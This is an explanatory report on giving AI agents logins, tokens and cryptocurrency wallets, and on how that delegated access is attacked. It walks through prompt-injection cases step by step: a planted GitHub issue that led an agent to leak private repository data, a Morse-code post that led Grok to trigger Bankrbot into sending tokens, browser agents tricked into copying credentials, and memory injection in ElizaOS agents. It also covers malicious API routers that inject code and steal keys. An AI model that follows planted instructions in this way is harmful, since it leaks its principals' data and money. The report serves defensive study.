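# Giving AI agents logins and wallets: how delegated access is attacked, and what hardware-rooted identity must guarantee

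## What an agent receives when it is given an account or a wallet

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses actions and carries them out through other software, without a person approving each step. To book a flight, an agent needs the customer's airline login and a way to pay. To repair a company's code, it needs permission to read and change that code. The *principal* is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The *relying party* is the service, such as an airline, bank or code host, that receives the agent's request and decides whether to accept it. A *credential* is what the agent presents to get the request accepted, such as a password, a token or a digital signature.

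People now commonly give agents credentials. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that, according to Meta in October 2026, 10 million people in the United States had downloaded the app for its Muse agent in 40 days, shopping was the most common use, and purchases averaged over $200. Tools that change something in the world, rather than only look things up, rose from 27% to 65% of usage, according to an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 that *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites.

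### The path of one authenticated action

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to comment on a bug report on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Many agents reach such services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard published by the AI company Anthropic in November 2024. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes its three parts. The *host* is the application that runs the model, such as a coding assistant. A *client* inside the host keeps the connection to the server open. The *server* offers a service's functions, such as posting a comment, to the host, and can run as a program on the user's computer or as a web service elsewhere.

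1. The host asks the server which tools it has. The server returns a list, in which each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that fixes what inputs it accepts. The host places this list in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it writes.
2. The model writes a proposed call: the name of the commenting tool, the number of the bug report and the words of the comment. So far nothing has happened outside the model, which has only produced text.
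3. The host reads the proposal. It may check the call against rules or ask the developer first. Then it sends the call to the server.
4. The server turns the call into a request to GitHub and attaches a credential.
5. GitHub checks the credential to establish who is making the request (*authentication*) and then decides whether that party may do what it asks (*authorization*). If both checks pass, GitHub posts the comment.
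6. The result goes back into the model's context, and the model proposes its next call.

The model doesn't need to see the credential, because ordinary program code attaches it in step 4. Whether the model can see it anyway depends on where the developer put it. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* lists two options, setting the credential on the server or putting it in the client's configuration. A stricter design uses a *credential broker*, a trusted component that attaches credentials to the agent's requests and keeps them out of the model's reach. In one system that *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys, a custodian holds the credentials, checks that the user approved a standard description of the operation, and carries out the operation itself.

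A remote MCP server adds a second login, because the client must authenticate to the server before the server authenticates to GitHub. The protocol has not fully settled how the server should log in to GitHub, and developers often write their own solution, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards. The paper also says a service should learn both which agent software is calling and which human delegated what to it. Often the agent presents the user's own credential, so the service's records show the user but not the agent or what the user delegated to it.

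*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Fernández-Fernández, 2026) argues that authentication and delegation may both be necessary for a request to count as authorized, but they are not sufficient. Even if the check in step 5 works perfectly, GitHub can confirm that the credential is genuine and covers comments, but it cannot tell from the credential whether the developer wanted this comment.

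### Secrets, keys and tokens

Passwords and API keys (long strings that programs use in place of passwords) are *bearer secrets*, which means they work for anyone who has a copy. The service checks whether the secret it receives matches its records, and a thief's copy also matches. Most access tokens are bearer secrets too.

A key pair removes the need to send the secret. It consists of two mathematically linked numbers, a *private key* that the owner keeps and a *public key* that anyone may know. The private key produces signatures and the public key checks them. In a test called *proof of possession*, the relying party sends the caller a fresh random number *n*. The caller returns *s* = Sign(private key, *n*), and the relying party accepts if Verify(public key, *n*, *s*) holds. An eavesdropper who records *s* cannot reuse it to log in, because the next login will use a different *n*.

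Passkeys, which many websites now offer in place of passwords, work on this principle, with a separate key pair for each site. The browser, not the user, determines which site a key may sign for, so a fake site cannot collect a usable login. Agents cannot simply adopt passkeys because, as Ganesan points out in *Agent Authenticator* (2026), every use requires a human gesture, such as a fingerprint. Any such signature also shows only that the caller controls the key. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) stresses that this is not evidence that the principal authorized the task.

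OAuth is the usual way to let one program into an account at another service without giving it the password. The program sends the user to the service's own login page, where the user logs in and sees the access the program has requested. If the user agrees, the service returns a one-time code. The program exchanges the code for an *access token*, which it presents with every later request. Current versions protect this exchange with a method called PKCE. The program generates a random value at the start, reveals only a number derived from it, and must produce the original to redeem the code, so somebody who intercepts the code cannot use it. The token carries a *scope*, the set of actions and resources it permits, such as reading a calendar but not deleting entries. The token normally expires, but it is still a bearer secret unless the service ties it to a key pair, as some do.

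A cryptocurrency wallet holds private keys, not money. The money is recorded on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly, under an address derived from a public key. To pay, the wallet signs a message naming the recipient and the amount. The network checks the signature and records the transfer. There is no separate login or later review, so the signature serves as authentication, authorization and payment.

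People call the transfer irreversible because no bank in the middle can cancel it. The word applies to the record, though, and stolen funds sometimes reach a company that can freeze them. The exchange Binance froze or recovered $2.85 billion of the $6.34 billion involved in an incident it reported on 29 October 2026, according to iProUP's *El CEO de Ledger advirtió que robos cripto impulsados por IA llegarán* (2026).

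### Four ways of handing over access

A principal can paste a password or API key into the agent's settings, let the agent use a browser that is already logged in, approve a scoped token, or give the agent some power over a wallet. Wallet access comes in two versions that have little in common, so the table separates them.

| What the agent gets | Who can copy it | What it permits | How the owner revokes it |
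|---|---|---|---|
| Password or API key | Anyone, and any program, that can read the place where it sits | With a password, nearly everything the owner can do; with a key, whatever the service attached to it | Change the password or delete the key, which also cuts off every other program using it |
| Logged-in browser session | Any program that can read the browser's stored session data | What the owner could do by clicking, until the site asks for a fresh login | Log out, or end all sessions from the account's settings |
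| Scoped token | Anyone who can read it, though a copy is useless alone if the service has tied it to a key | The actions and resources in its scope, until it expires | Withdraw that one program's access, or let the token run out |
| Wallet key | Anyone who can read the key or its backup phrase | Every payment the wallet can make | Impossible; the owner can only move the funds to a new wallet first |
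| Limited wallet permission | Anyone who can read the agent's own key, if software stores it | Payments inside set rules, such as a daily maximum | Cancel the permission; payments already made stand |

A pasted key is the easiest kind of access to set up, but the hardest to trace. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared API keys, while 21.9% treated each agent as a separate identity. When several agents share a key, the service cannot identify which one acted, and the owner cannot revoke one agent's access without revoking the others'.

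Giving an agent a browser session takes even less effort, since the user has already logged in. After a login, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each request in place of the password. An agent that drives this browser inherits the login, and its clicks look to the site like the user's. It goes through no consent page, and no scope limits its access, because the site designed its pages for people. South warns that such agents bypass the authorization controls that services built into their programming interfaces.

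Scoped tokens are the best option in principle, because the principal sees a list of permissions, the service can identify the program holding the token, and one click revokes it. But the principal can choose only among the scopes a service offers, and some services offer none. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (Trail of Bits, 2025) notes that many of the services people want to connect to a model do not support OAuth, so their users have to supply a long-lived API key.

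The choice of version matters more for wallets than for anything else in the table. An agent that holds the wallet's main key can empty it. Alternatively, the agent can have its own key with limits attached. Ledger, a French maker of cryptocurrency wallets, describes a set-up in which each agent gets its own key pair, linked at the start to the user's signing device, so that the payment system can check that an agent's request traces back to the user. Ledger's guide to agent security gives as examples a limit of $500 a day and a list of three approved contracts. A request outside the limits goes to the owner for approval. When the principal signs such limits, they form a *mandate*, a statement of what the agent may do, where, for how much and until when.

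### How an agent differs from a person or an ordinary program

Companies have given software passwords and keys for decades. A payroll program with access to a bank account follows its code, and the text in an invoice does not normally change what it does. A language model, however, reads its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the content those tools return as one stream of text, and any of it can influence the next action. In a *prompt injection* attack, an attacker plants text where the agent will read it, and the agent follows the text as an instruction. The agent then becomes what security engineers call a *confused deputy*, a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it by someone who lacks that authority.

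People also fall for planted text, as phishing shows, but an agent reads far more of it because its job often includes reading strangers' bug reports, web pages and emails. It also tends to hold more access than any one task needs. Ganesan observes that coding agents inherit whatever credentials are in the developer's environment, from cloud logins to the keys for publishing software. These agents also start other programs. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes a working agent as often being a tree of processes, with the host at the root and servers, command shells and browsers below it. Safeguards inside the agent do not monitor what those subprocesses do. Agents also act so quickly that a mistaken payment can go through before the owner has read the first notification.

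Pascal Gauthier, Ledger's chief executive, writes in *Revenge of the Atoms* (2026) that once people give agents authority over money, the agents "become the ultimate targets". Gauthier also asks how an agent knows that its owner is the one asking, and how the owner can be sure of talking to the right agent. Ledger's guide credits Gauthier with the line that giving agents "our logins, credit cards, and identities is a security nightmare". However, Ian Rogers, another Ledger executive, claims it in Ledger's *Securing Your Agents With A Hardware Root of Trust* (2026) as a remark from a talk in October 2025.

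Ledger sells the remedy that both executives recommend. Its hardware signers keep private keys in a *secure element*, a chip that signs without releasing the key, and it has sold more than eight million devices. *Ledger Announces New Phone-Like Crypto Wallet at the Worst Possible Time* (Torpey, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company announced an $899 model with built-in controls for AI agents. It is plausible that agents with money attract thieves, but Gauthier's essay also claims that software cannot secure these agents and hardware can, which needs independent evidence. iProUP reports Gauthier's forecast of $12 billion in cryptocurrency thefts for 2026, up from $9 billion the year before, but this figure does not settle the matter because it covers thefts of every kind and does not separate out those that went through an agent.

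Others reply that this is an old access-control problem with a new component. South writes that an agent calling an outside service is acting as a client application, and that the practices engineers developed for web and mobile applications apply equally to it. This argument has considerable merit, since a key that grants too much access and never expires is dangerous in any program, and the fix is the same. South finds that existing OAuth methods work well when a user is present and one organisation controls both the agent and the services.

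The reply weakens as agents get more freedom. Agents can find other agents while running and pass work to them, and *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that this makes access rules written for a predefined set of states impractical. South also sees a difference in how people instruct agents. Clicking "approve" on a form clearly grants permission. Forwarding a long email thread with the words "please sort this out" leaves the agent to work out what its principal has permitted, and no token records the answer. The old tools are still needed to control who may do what, but they were never built to determine whether the principal meant the agent to take a particular permitted action.

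### How agents authenticate in practice

The most quoted figures come from Astrix, a company that sells credential management for agents. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) covers 5,205 open-source MCP server projects that Astrix collected from GitHub. Astrix had a language model read each project's description file. About 88% of the servers needed credentials. About 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, which last a long time and which owners rarely replace, and 8.5% used OAuth. Of the servers that used API keys, 79% took them from environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts.

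These numbers are rough. Nearly a third of the collected projects were not real servers, the search favoured popular projects, and nobody inspected the code. Skverer thinks the 88% figure is probably inaccurate, since a file may mention credentials in passing. The model also could not classify the credentials of a further 26.4% of servers. Still, among those it did classify, static secrets outnumbered OAuth by about six to one, and such errors would have to be very lopsided to reverse that.

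A newer study, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found 7,973 live servers on the public internet and contacted each one. Of these, 40.55% required no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29% used a static token or key. The OAuth figure does not show a rise from Astrix's 8.5%, because Astrix recorded which credentials a server uses to reach the service behind it, whereas this study recorded what a client must present to reach the server itself. Many of the servers Astrix counted also run on the user's own machine.

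When Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the unprotected servers, most were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 internal customer records from a company that had meant to keep the server private. Of the servers that used OAuth, the researchers could fully test 119, and all of them had at least one flaw in their login process.

Padilla's tests in July 2026 found that 91.8% of 414 public servers lacked OAuth. This figure is worse than the earlier one but does not contradict it, because the study found its servers through different sources and a server without OAuth may still require a static key. Such numbers are partly due to the first version of MCP, which required no authentication. Later versions prescribe OAuth 2.1 for remote servers that do authenticate, but Padilla notes that a server may still leave it out. Hosting also makes a difference. *Characterizing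 Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found no server that admitted callers without authentication on Smithery, a platform that runs MCP servers for their developers and puts its own OAuth login in front of them. Among servers hosted elsewhere, 35% admitted callers without authentication.

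## Making an agent misuse access it legitimately holds

An attacker who can get an agent to read their text can lead it to use its password or key, without having to steal either. The request then passes every check the service makes, because the only thing wrong with it is where the instruction came from.

### The confused deputy

The problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file for it to write debugging notes to. The compiler also kept usage statistics for the programming language in a file called STAT, in the system directory SYSX. The operators gave it permission to write to files in SYSX so that it could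 update STAT.

The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging notes. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed this because the compiler held the licence, and the notes overwrote the billing records.

Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler can't refuse every file outside the customer's directory, because people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It can't refuse everything in SYSX either, since some users may have legitimate access there. A list of sensitive file names would need an update whenever someone added a sensitive file. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer who runs it and its licence. Its request to open BILL had no way to specify which authority to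 use.

Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities. A request to write to BILL on the customer's authority would then fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the company had other kinds of authority besides access to files. Hardy's preferred solution is a *capability*, a reference that identifies a thing and permits its use. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the customer would give the compiler another for the output file. A customer with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for it to give, so knowing the file's name wouldn't be enough to get the compiler to overwrite it.

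### Prompt injection with a valid credential

An AI agent is in much the same position as the compiler, but it is worse off in one respect, because a stranger's comment can change its task. The compiler's code treated whatever the customer typed only as a file name.

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of attack formally. At step *t*, the agent's context *c*ₜ = (*p*ₜ, *d*ₜ, *k*, *h*ₜ) consists of the user's prompt, outside data, fixed background knowledge and the stored history of past interactions. The model assigns each possible sequence of actions *a* a probability P(*a* | *c*ₜ), and the agent carries out the most likely one. The attacker adds text δ to one part of the context so that a forbidden sequence *a*\* becomes likely. Adding δ to *d*ₜ is an indirect prompt injection, and adding it to *h*ₜ is a memory injection. The notation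 has no term for the agent's credentials because the attacker never touches them.

In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner demonstrated the mechanism on GitHub with a test user who had one public repository (a project's folder of code) and several private ones. The user connected Claude Desktop, an application that runs Anthropic's models, to GitHub through GitHub's own MCP server. One login covered all the repositories.

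Anyone can file a bug report on a public repository. The researchers filed one that asked for more information about the project's author. When the user asked the agent to look at the open reports, the agent read the planted one, opened the user's private repositories to find the information, and put it into a proposed change to the public repository, where everyone could read it. The agent disclosed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

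The model was Claude 4 Opus, one of Anthropic's newest models at the time. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but many users switch to "Always Allow" and stop monitoring the calls.

heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* makes clear that the demonstration used no bug in the server. The agent could read private data because it worked on the user's account. GitHub therefore couldn't remove the weakness by patching the server. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, calls the combination behind it the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Many developers have all of these at once. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* counts as exposed any developer whose single token reaches both public and private repositories.

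In August 2025 GitHub described a partial defence that scans MCP calls involving public repositories for passwords and keys and blocks any it finds. It would catch an API key in the proposed change but not a salary, which doesn't look like a credential. Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, recommends a rule that lets an agent work with only one repository per session. This is close to Hardy's solution, since the agent's authority then extends only to what the user named. The rule would have stopped this leak, but a planted comment could still mislead the agent within that one repository.

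### The Grok and Bankrbot transfer

On 4 May 2026 an attacker used planted text and two AI systems, Grok and Bankrbot, to move real money. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI that answers posts on the social network X. Bankrbot is a trading bot that carries out payments people request in ordinary language, including in posts on X. Its operator, Bankr, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot, and had created one for Grok's account. According to Bankr's developer, known as 0xDeployer, whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. Rivera Campos (2026) concludes in *How Grok got prompt-injected* that anyone who could influence Grok's posts effectively controlled its wallet.

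The post that started the attack is no longer on X, so the sequence rests on reports. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs it in four steps:

1. **Membership.** Before the attack, Grok's wallet held a Bankr Club Membership NFT, a unique token on the blockchain that worked like a membership card. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the attacker had reportedly sent it there. Rivera Campos writes that it let the wallet bypass Bankr's standard transfer limits. CryptoSlate is more cautious and treats the token as only part of the explanation.
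2. **The encoded post.** The attacker posted a message in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it. The message was an instruction to send 3 billion DRB, a cryptocurrency, to a particular address.
3. **Grok's reply.** Grok translated the message into plain English and posted the result publicly, including the tag that calls Bankrbot.
4. **The payment.** Bankrbot treated Grok's post as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens.

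Estimates of the loss range from $150,000 to about $200,000. The AI Incident Database puts it at about $200,000, CryptoSlate at $155,000 to $200,000, and Rivera Campos at $150,000 to $174,000. OECD's AI-generated summary, *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, gives $150,000 to $200,000. The estimates probably differ partly because the token's price became unstable when the recipient sold the tokens soon after the transfer.

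0xDeployer said 80% of the funds came back and that the DRB community would discuss the remaining 20%. According to Rivera Campos, the money came back only after members of that community identified the attacker. The wallet's owner had no way to undo the payment, and a thief who stayed anonymous might have kept everything.

Nobody stole a private key, and Grok did nothing unusual. Translating Morse code is a harmless request, and a better model would have done it at least as well. Bankrbot also correctly identified the post as coming from Grok's account. The fault was in the rule that treated anything this account posted as the owner's wish, even though Grok's job was to answer strangers. Grok's account had authority over a wallet, just as the compiler had its licence, and the attacker supplied the text that the account posted.

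According to 0xDeployer, an earlier version of Bankr's bot had a fixed block on Grok's replies, so that one model's output could not steer another. The developers left the block out when they rewrote the bot. Bankr has since added a stronger one and has pointed owners to a setting that turns off payments ordered through replies on X. The block on Grok resembles the file-name checks that Hardy rejected. It protects against one known case, and only if each new version of the code includes it.

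### Logged-in browsers and planted memories

AI browsers give an attacker a wider choice of targets, because the agent can open any site where the user is logged in. In June 2026, the browser-security company LayerX published a test of five such browsers and one extension: OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. The user opened a web page with a puzzle and asked the agent to solve it. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and the agent learned to give them. The last step was to open a web address and copy the text there. The address led to the user's work repository on GitHub, where the researchers had put a file with login details for a server. All six agents copied the details and gave them to the puzzle page.

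LayerX argues that the agents copied the text because they had come to believe they were in a game where real-world rules did not apply. That may be right, but LayerX reports no test with an ordinary page that made the same request, so the agents might have copied the text without the game. In either case, the browser used the user's GitHub login on the attacker's behalf, without the attacker ever obtaining it.

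LayerX reported the problem to the companies between October 2025 and January 2026, so the test covered older versions. OpenAI fixed the problem, but Anthropic's patch failed. Perplexity closed the report, and the makers of the other three browsers did not respond. Users of those browsers can't assume the agent is any safer now.

Independent researchers at the University of Washington also exploited a browser agent so that one website could steal information from another site embedded in it, as if an advertisement on an email site could read the user's messages. They found conditions that would allow similar attacks in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. David Kohlbrenner, a senior researcher on the team, concluded that "browser agents aren't ready for the public." Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer.

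In these cases the agent acts on the planted text soon after reading it. Patlan and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker can also plant the text and wait. They worked with ElizaOS, a framework for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. At the time, bots built with it managed more than $25 million in total.

For their first and simplest attack, the researchers connected an agent to an X account and a wallet, then asked it in a public reply to send 0.001 ETH, a small amount of the cryptocurrency Ether, to "my other account". The agent sent the money, first on a test network and then on the real one. ElizaOS keeps private keys away from the model, much as a credential broker does. This protected the key, but the model could still call the payment function.

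As a defence, the researchers wrapped text from X in tags and told the model to treat it as untrusted data, which stopped the simple attack. The tags resemble Tymshare's command for choosing between authorities because they mark whose words are whose. The operating system enforced the choice made with that command, but the tags are only more text for the model to interpret.

The memory attack gets around them. An attacker, Melissa, sends the agent a message on the chat service Discord with false instructions about where to send money, followed by an ordinary question. The agent answers the question and stores the whole message. Later another user, Bob, asks the agent on X to transfer some Ether. Because the agent uses one memory for both services, it retrieves Melissa's message with the rest of its history and sends Bob's money to her address.

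Bob did ask for a transfer, so checking who made the request doesn't reveal the error. He could catch it if a separate device showed him the recipient's address before he approved the payment.

Patlan and colleagues then built a benchmark of more than 150 blockchain tasks and 500 attack cases. Warnings in the prompt did not reliably protect agents with corrupted memories. Training the model further helped much more, and the agents remained useful on single-step tasks. The models in that study are now well out of date, so its success rates are of little use for judging current ones. But an agent that mixes strangers' messages into the memory it uses for payments still gives attackers a way to corrupt that memory, whichever model it runs.

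### How small risks add up

Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability *p* each time an agent encounters one, and that the encounters are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* encounters is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.5% and *n* = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. With *p* = 0.1% it is still 63%. To keep the chance below 1%, *p* would have to be about 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

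An encounter here means that the agent reads text an attacker wrote to mislead it. Most web pages contain no such text. An agent that reads only its owner's files may never reach 1,000 encounters. One that answers strangers in public, as Grok does, could reach that number quickly, because an attacker can try again just by writing another post.

Assuming independence makes the result too high for one agent facing repeated attacks. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated software through a graphical interface without added safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 99% after 24 attempts, but it was 78.6% after 200. Evidently, attempts almost always fail for some attacks or tasks and succeed early for others. Such differences always make at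 least one success less likely than the formula suggests for the same average rate.

A thousand encounters with a 0.5% attack success rate produce five successful attacks on average, whether or not the encounters are independent. If they are not, the successful attacks come in clusters, and a text that misleads one agent is likely to mislead many others running the same model. For a company with thousands of customers, that is worse than the same number of scattered successful attacks.

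### Whether better models solve the problem

Published rates support the counterargument that models are getting better at ignoring planted instructions. The table draws on Anthropic's tests and a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, as reported by VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder.

| Model | Setting | Successful attacks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
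| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Coding, attacks that adapt to the model | 0.41%, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8 | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan's general test, after 15 attempts | 2.0%, against 5.5% for Opus 4.8 | The Decoder |

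The rows come from different tests, so only figures within a row are comparable. Within rows, the improvements are large. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest rate yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, and Opus 5 beat it the following month, with 2.0% against 2.6%. The July rates may not hold for newer models such as Fable 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

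Whether a prompt injection succeeds depends as much on the setting as on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test, but most attacks succeeded when it used a graphical interface. A buyer told only that a model "resists prompt injection" cannot tell which of these results applies.

Even a measured rate of zero only sets an upper limit on the true rate. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of attacks, each tried once, zero successes would rule out a true rate above about 2.3% with 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a success. In Gray Swan's test, a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts is roughly 0.13% per attempt if the attempts are independent, which is close to the lower rate in the worked example.

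Real attackers also look for a text that works and reuse it, rather than choosing texts at random. In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, the independent researcher veganmosfet (2026) tested such a text on Fable 5 in July. The user asked the agent only to summarise a repository that contained a simple description file. In some of the ten runs, the agent ran untrusted code from the internet without asking. In two runs it inspected the code more carefully and refused, and four runs triggered the safety classifiers, separate filters that look for dangerous content. The researcher judged Fable 5 probably more robust than Opus 4.8. Ten runs are far too few for a precise rate, but an attack designed for one situation clearly did much better than the 0.41% average would suggest.

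AI companies have been cautious about claiming to have solved prompt injection. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that test attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded 1% of the time and describes this as a meaningful risk. Anthropic explains that the attacker was an automated program that tries and combines many techniques known to work.

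Better models also can't fix a system that treats the wrong text as authorization. A model with a perfect score on all these tests could still have translated the Morse code, because the request to Grok was ordinary. Bankrbot needed a rule about whose messages could authorize transfers. Some developers now put a separate transaction checker between the model and the wallet for this purpose.

Whether a low attack success rate is acceptable depends on how much damage a single success does. If an agent posts a foolish comment once in 1,000 attacks, its owner can delete the comment. Nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency payment, so one success may be all the attacker needs. If an agent holds the main key to a wallet with $50,000 in it and faces 1,000 independent attacks, each with a 0.1% chance of success, the owner has a 63% chance of losing the whole amount. If the agent can spend at most $500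 a day, the same attacks still succeed once on average, but the owner loses only about $500. Without that limit, a model ten times as robust would lower the chance of losing the full $50,000 to about 10%, which is still high.

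## Stealing the credential from the agent's surroundings

A thief who copies an agent's password, key or token can use it from any computer, for anything it permits, until somebody revokes it. This gives the thief more freedom than misleading the agent would, because a misled agent can do only what it is able to do while it is running. Rules inside the agent don't protect against credential theft, and neither does a model that resists prompt injection perfectly.

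### Where the copies are

Suppose a developer keeps a cloud key in a settings file and asks a coding agent why a program won't start. The agent opens the file, and the key becomes part of the conversation. The host sends the conversation to the company that runs the model, and usually resends it with each later request. The agent may also write the conversation to a log or keep part of it in memory, which can leave more copies of the key.

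| Where a copy lies | How it gets there | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The user pastes it, or a file or command output contains it | The model, the company running it and every service in between |
| Logs and memory | The agent saves what it has read | Anyone who can open the stored files, and often the agent in later sessions |
| Configuration file | The user or an installer writes it there | Usually any program running under the user's account |
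| Environment variable | The system passes it to the agent at the start | The agent and, unless someone filters it out, every program the agent starts |
| Relay service | The agent's traffic passes through it | The relay's operator and anyone who breaks into the relay |

Developers often tell their version-control software to ignore a settings file so that it never reaches GitHub, but malicious software on the same computer can still open the file. *Protecting secrets*, a set of UT Austin course slides, calls it a common misunderstanding to think that ignoring the file makes it safe. According to Rekt News' *Blockchain Security Brief*, malicious software now copies configuration files, API keys and private memory from OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own machines.

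A thief can sometimes steal an agent's credentials without getting any software onto its machine. In January 2026 the blockchain-security company SlowMist warned that several installations of the assistant Clawdbot were open to the internet without a login, which put hundreds of API keys and private chat logs at risk, according to ForkLog's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Clawdbot AI Agent for Cryptocurrency Theft*. A service the agent signs up to can also leak the agent's key. Okta's *Agents run amok* reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, left a key to its database in the code of its public web page, and that the database held the API keys of registered agents.

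### Why a router sees everything

An API router is a service that forwards an agent's requests to model providers and returns the replies. It lets a developer reach many models with one key and switch models when one fails. Some routers are also cheap. Willison (2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard into resellers, mostly in China, who offer large discounts by abusing free trials, sending requests through other companies' unprotected support bots or using stolen credit cards.

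Web connections use an encryption protocol called TLS, which stops outsiders from reading traffic between the two ends of a connection. The agent's connection ends at the router, which decrypts the request and sends it to the provider over a second encrypted connection. The reply comes back the same way. The router therefore has both the request and the reply in plain text, including any key the agent has read, and can change them.

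*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes how routers form chains. A developer may buy access from a reseller, who buys from an aggregator, who uses a larger router, which contacts the company hosting the model. All four can read the traffic, but the developer chose only the first and cannot see the others.

### What 428 routers did

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers bought through online shops and 400 free ones collected from public communities. They opened an account with each router and connected a coding agent through it. The agent worked on ordinary programming tasks and carried out every command that came back, in a sandbox isolated so that harmful commands could do no damage. The researchers monitored its network connections, files and running programs. They counted a router as injecting code only if it had replaced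 part of a command with a program or package that an attacker controlled.

Theft is harder to observe because a router can copy a key without changing anything. The researchers therefore planted *canary credentials*, working credentials that exist only to show their owner when someone uses them. They sent login details for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, through the routers and watched the account for activity. They also planted the private key of an Ethereum wallet holding a small amount of money. No one else had a legitimate reason to use either credential, so any use meant that someone had taken it from the traffic.

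| What the router did | Paid (28) | Free (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into a command | 1 | 8 |
| Injected code only under certain conditions (included above) | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

The wallet held less than $50. Of the two routers that injected code selectively, one waited until it had handled 50 requests. The other acted only on projects written in Rust or Go, and only when the agent was running commands without asking the user. A developer who tried either router briefly, with confirmation prompts on, would have seen nothing wrong.

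The study is often misquoted. *Router-Side Injection* (Vaughan, 2026), for example, says that 26 routers injected malicious tool calls, but the study found only nine. The figure of 26 probably also includes the 17 routers that used AWS credentials, which is a different offence. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts the two separately, with nine routers that injected code and 18 that abused credentials (the 17 plus the one that emptied the wallet). Some routers may have done both, so the number that did at least one is between 18 and 27.

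These are minimum counts for the routers tested. A canary key reveals theft only when someone uses it, so a router that stored stolen keys for later would go undetected. A canary key also cannot show which router in a chain took it. The tests may not have met the conditions under which other routers would have injected code.

The paid routers look better in the table than the evidence warrants. If 4.25% of paid routers used stolen AWS credentials, the same share as free routers, there would still be about a 30% chance of finding none in a sample of 28. The results are also weak evidence about large commercial routers and those that companies run privately, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities.

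### The two decoy studies

Liu and colleagues also tested whether an honest router could expose its users. In the first study, they deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators use. Strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure usage). The researchers could see more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They could not always tell from the provider's logs whether a router operator or someone else had used the key.

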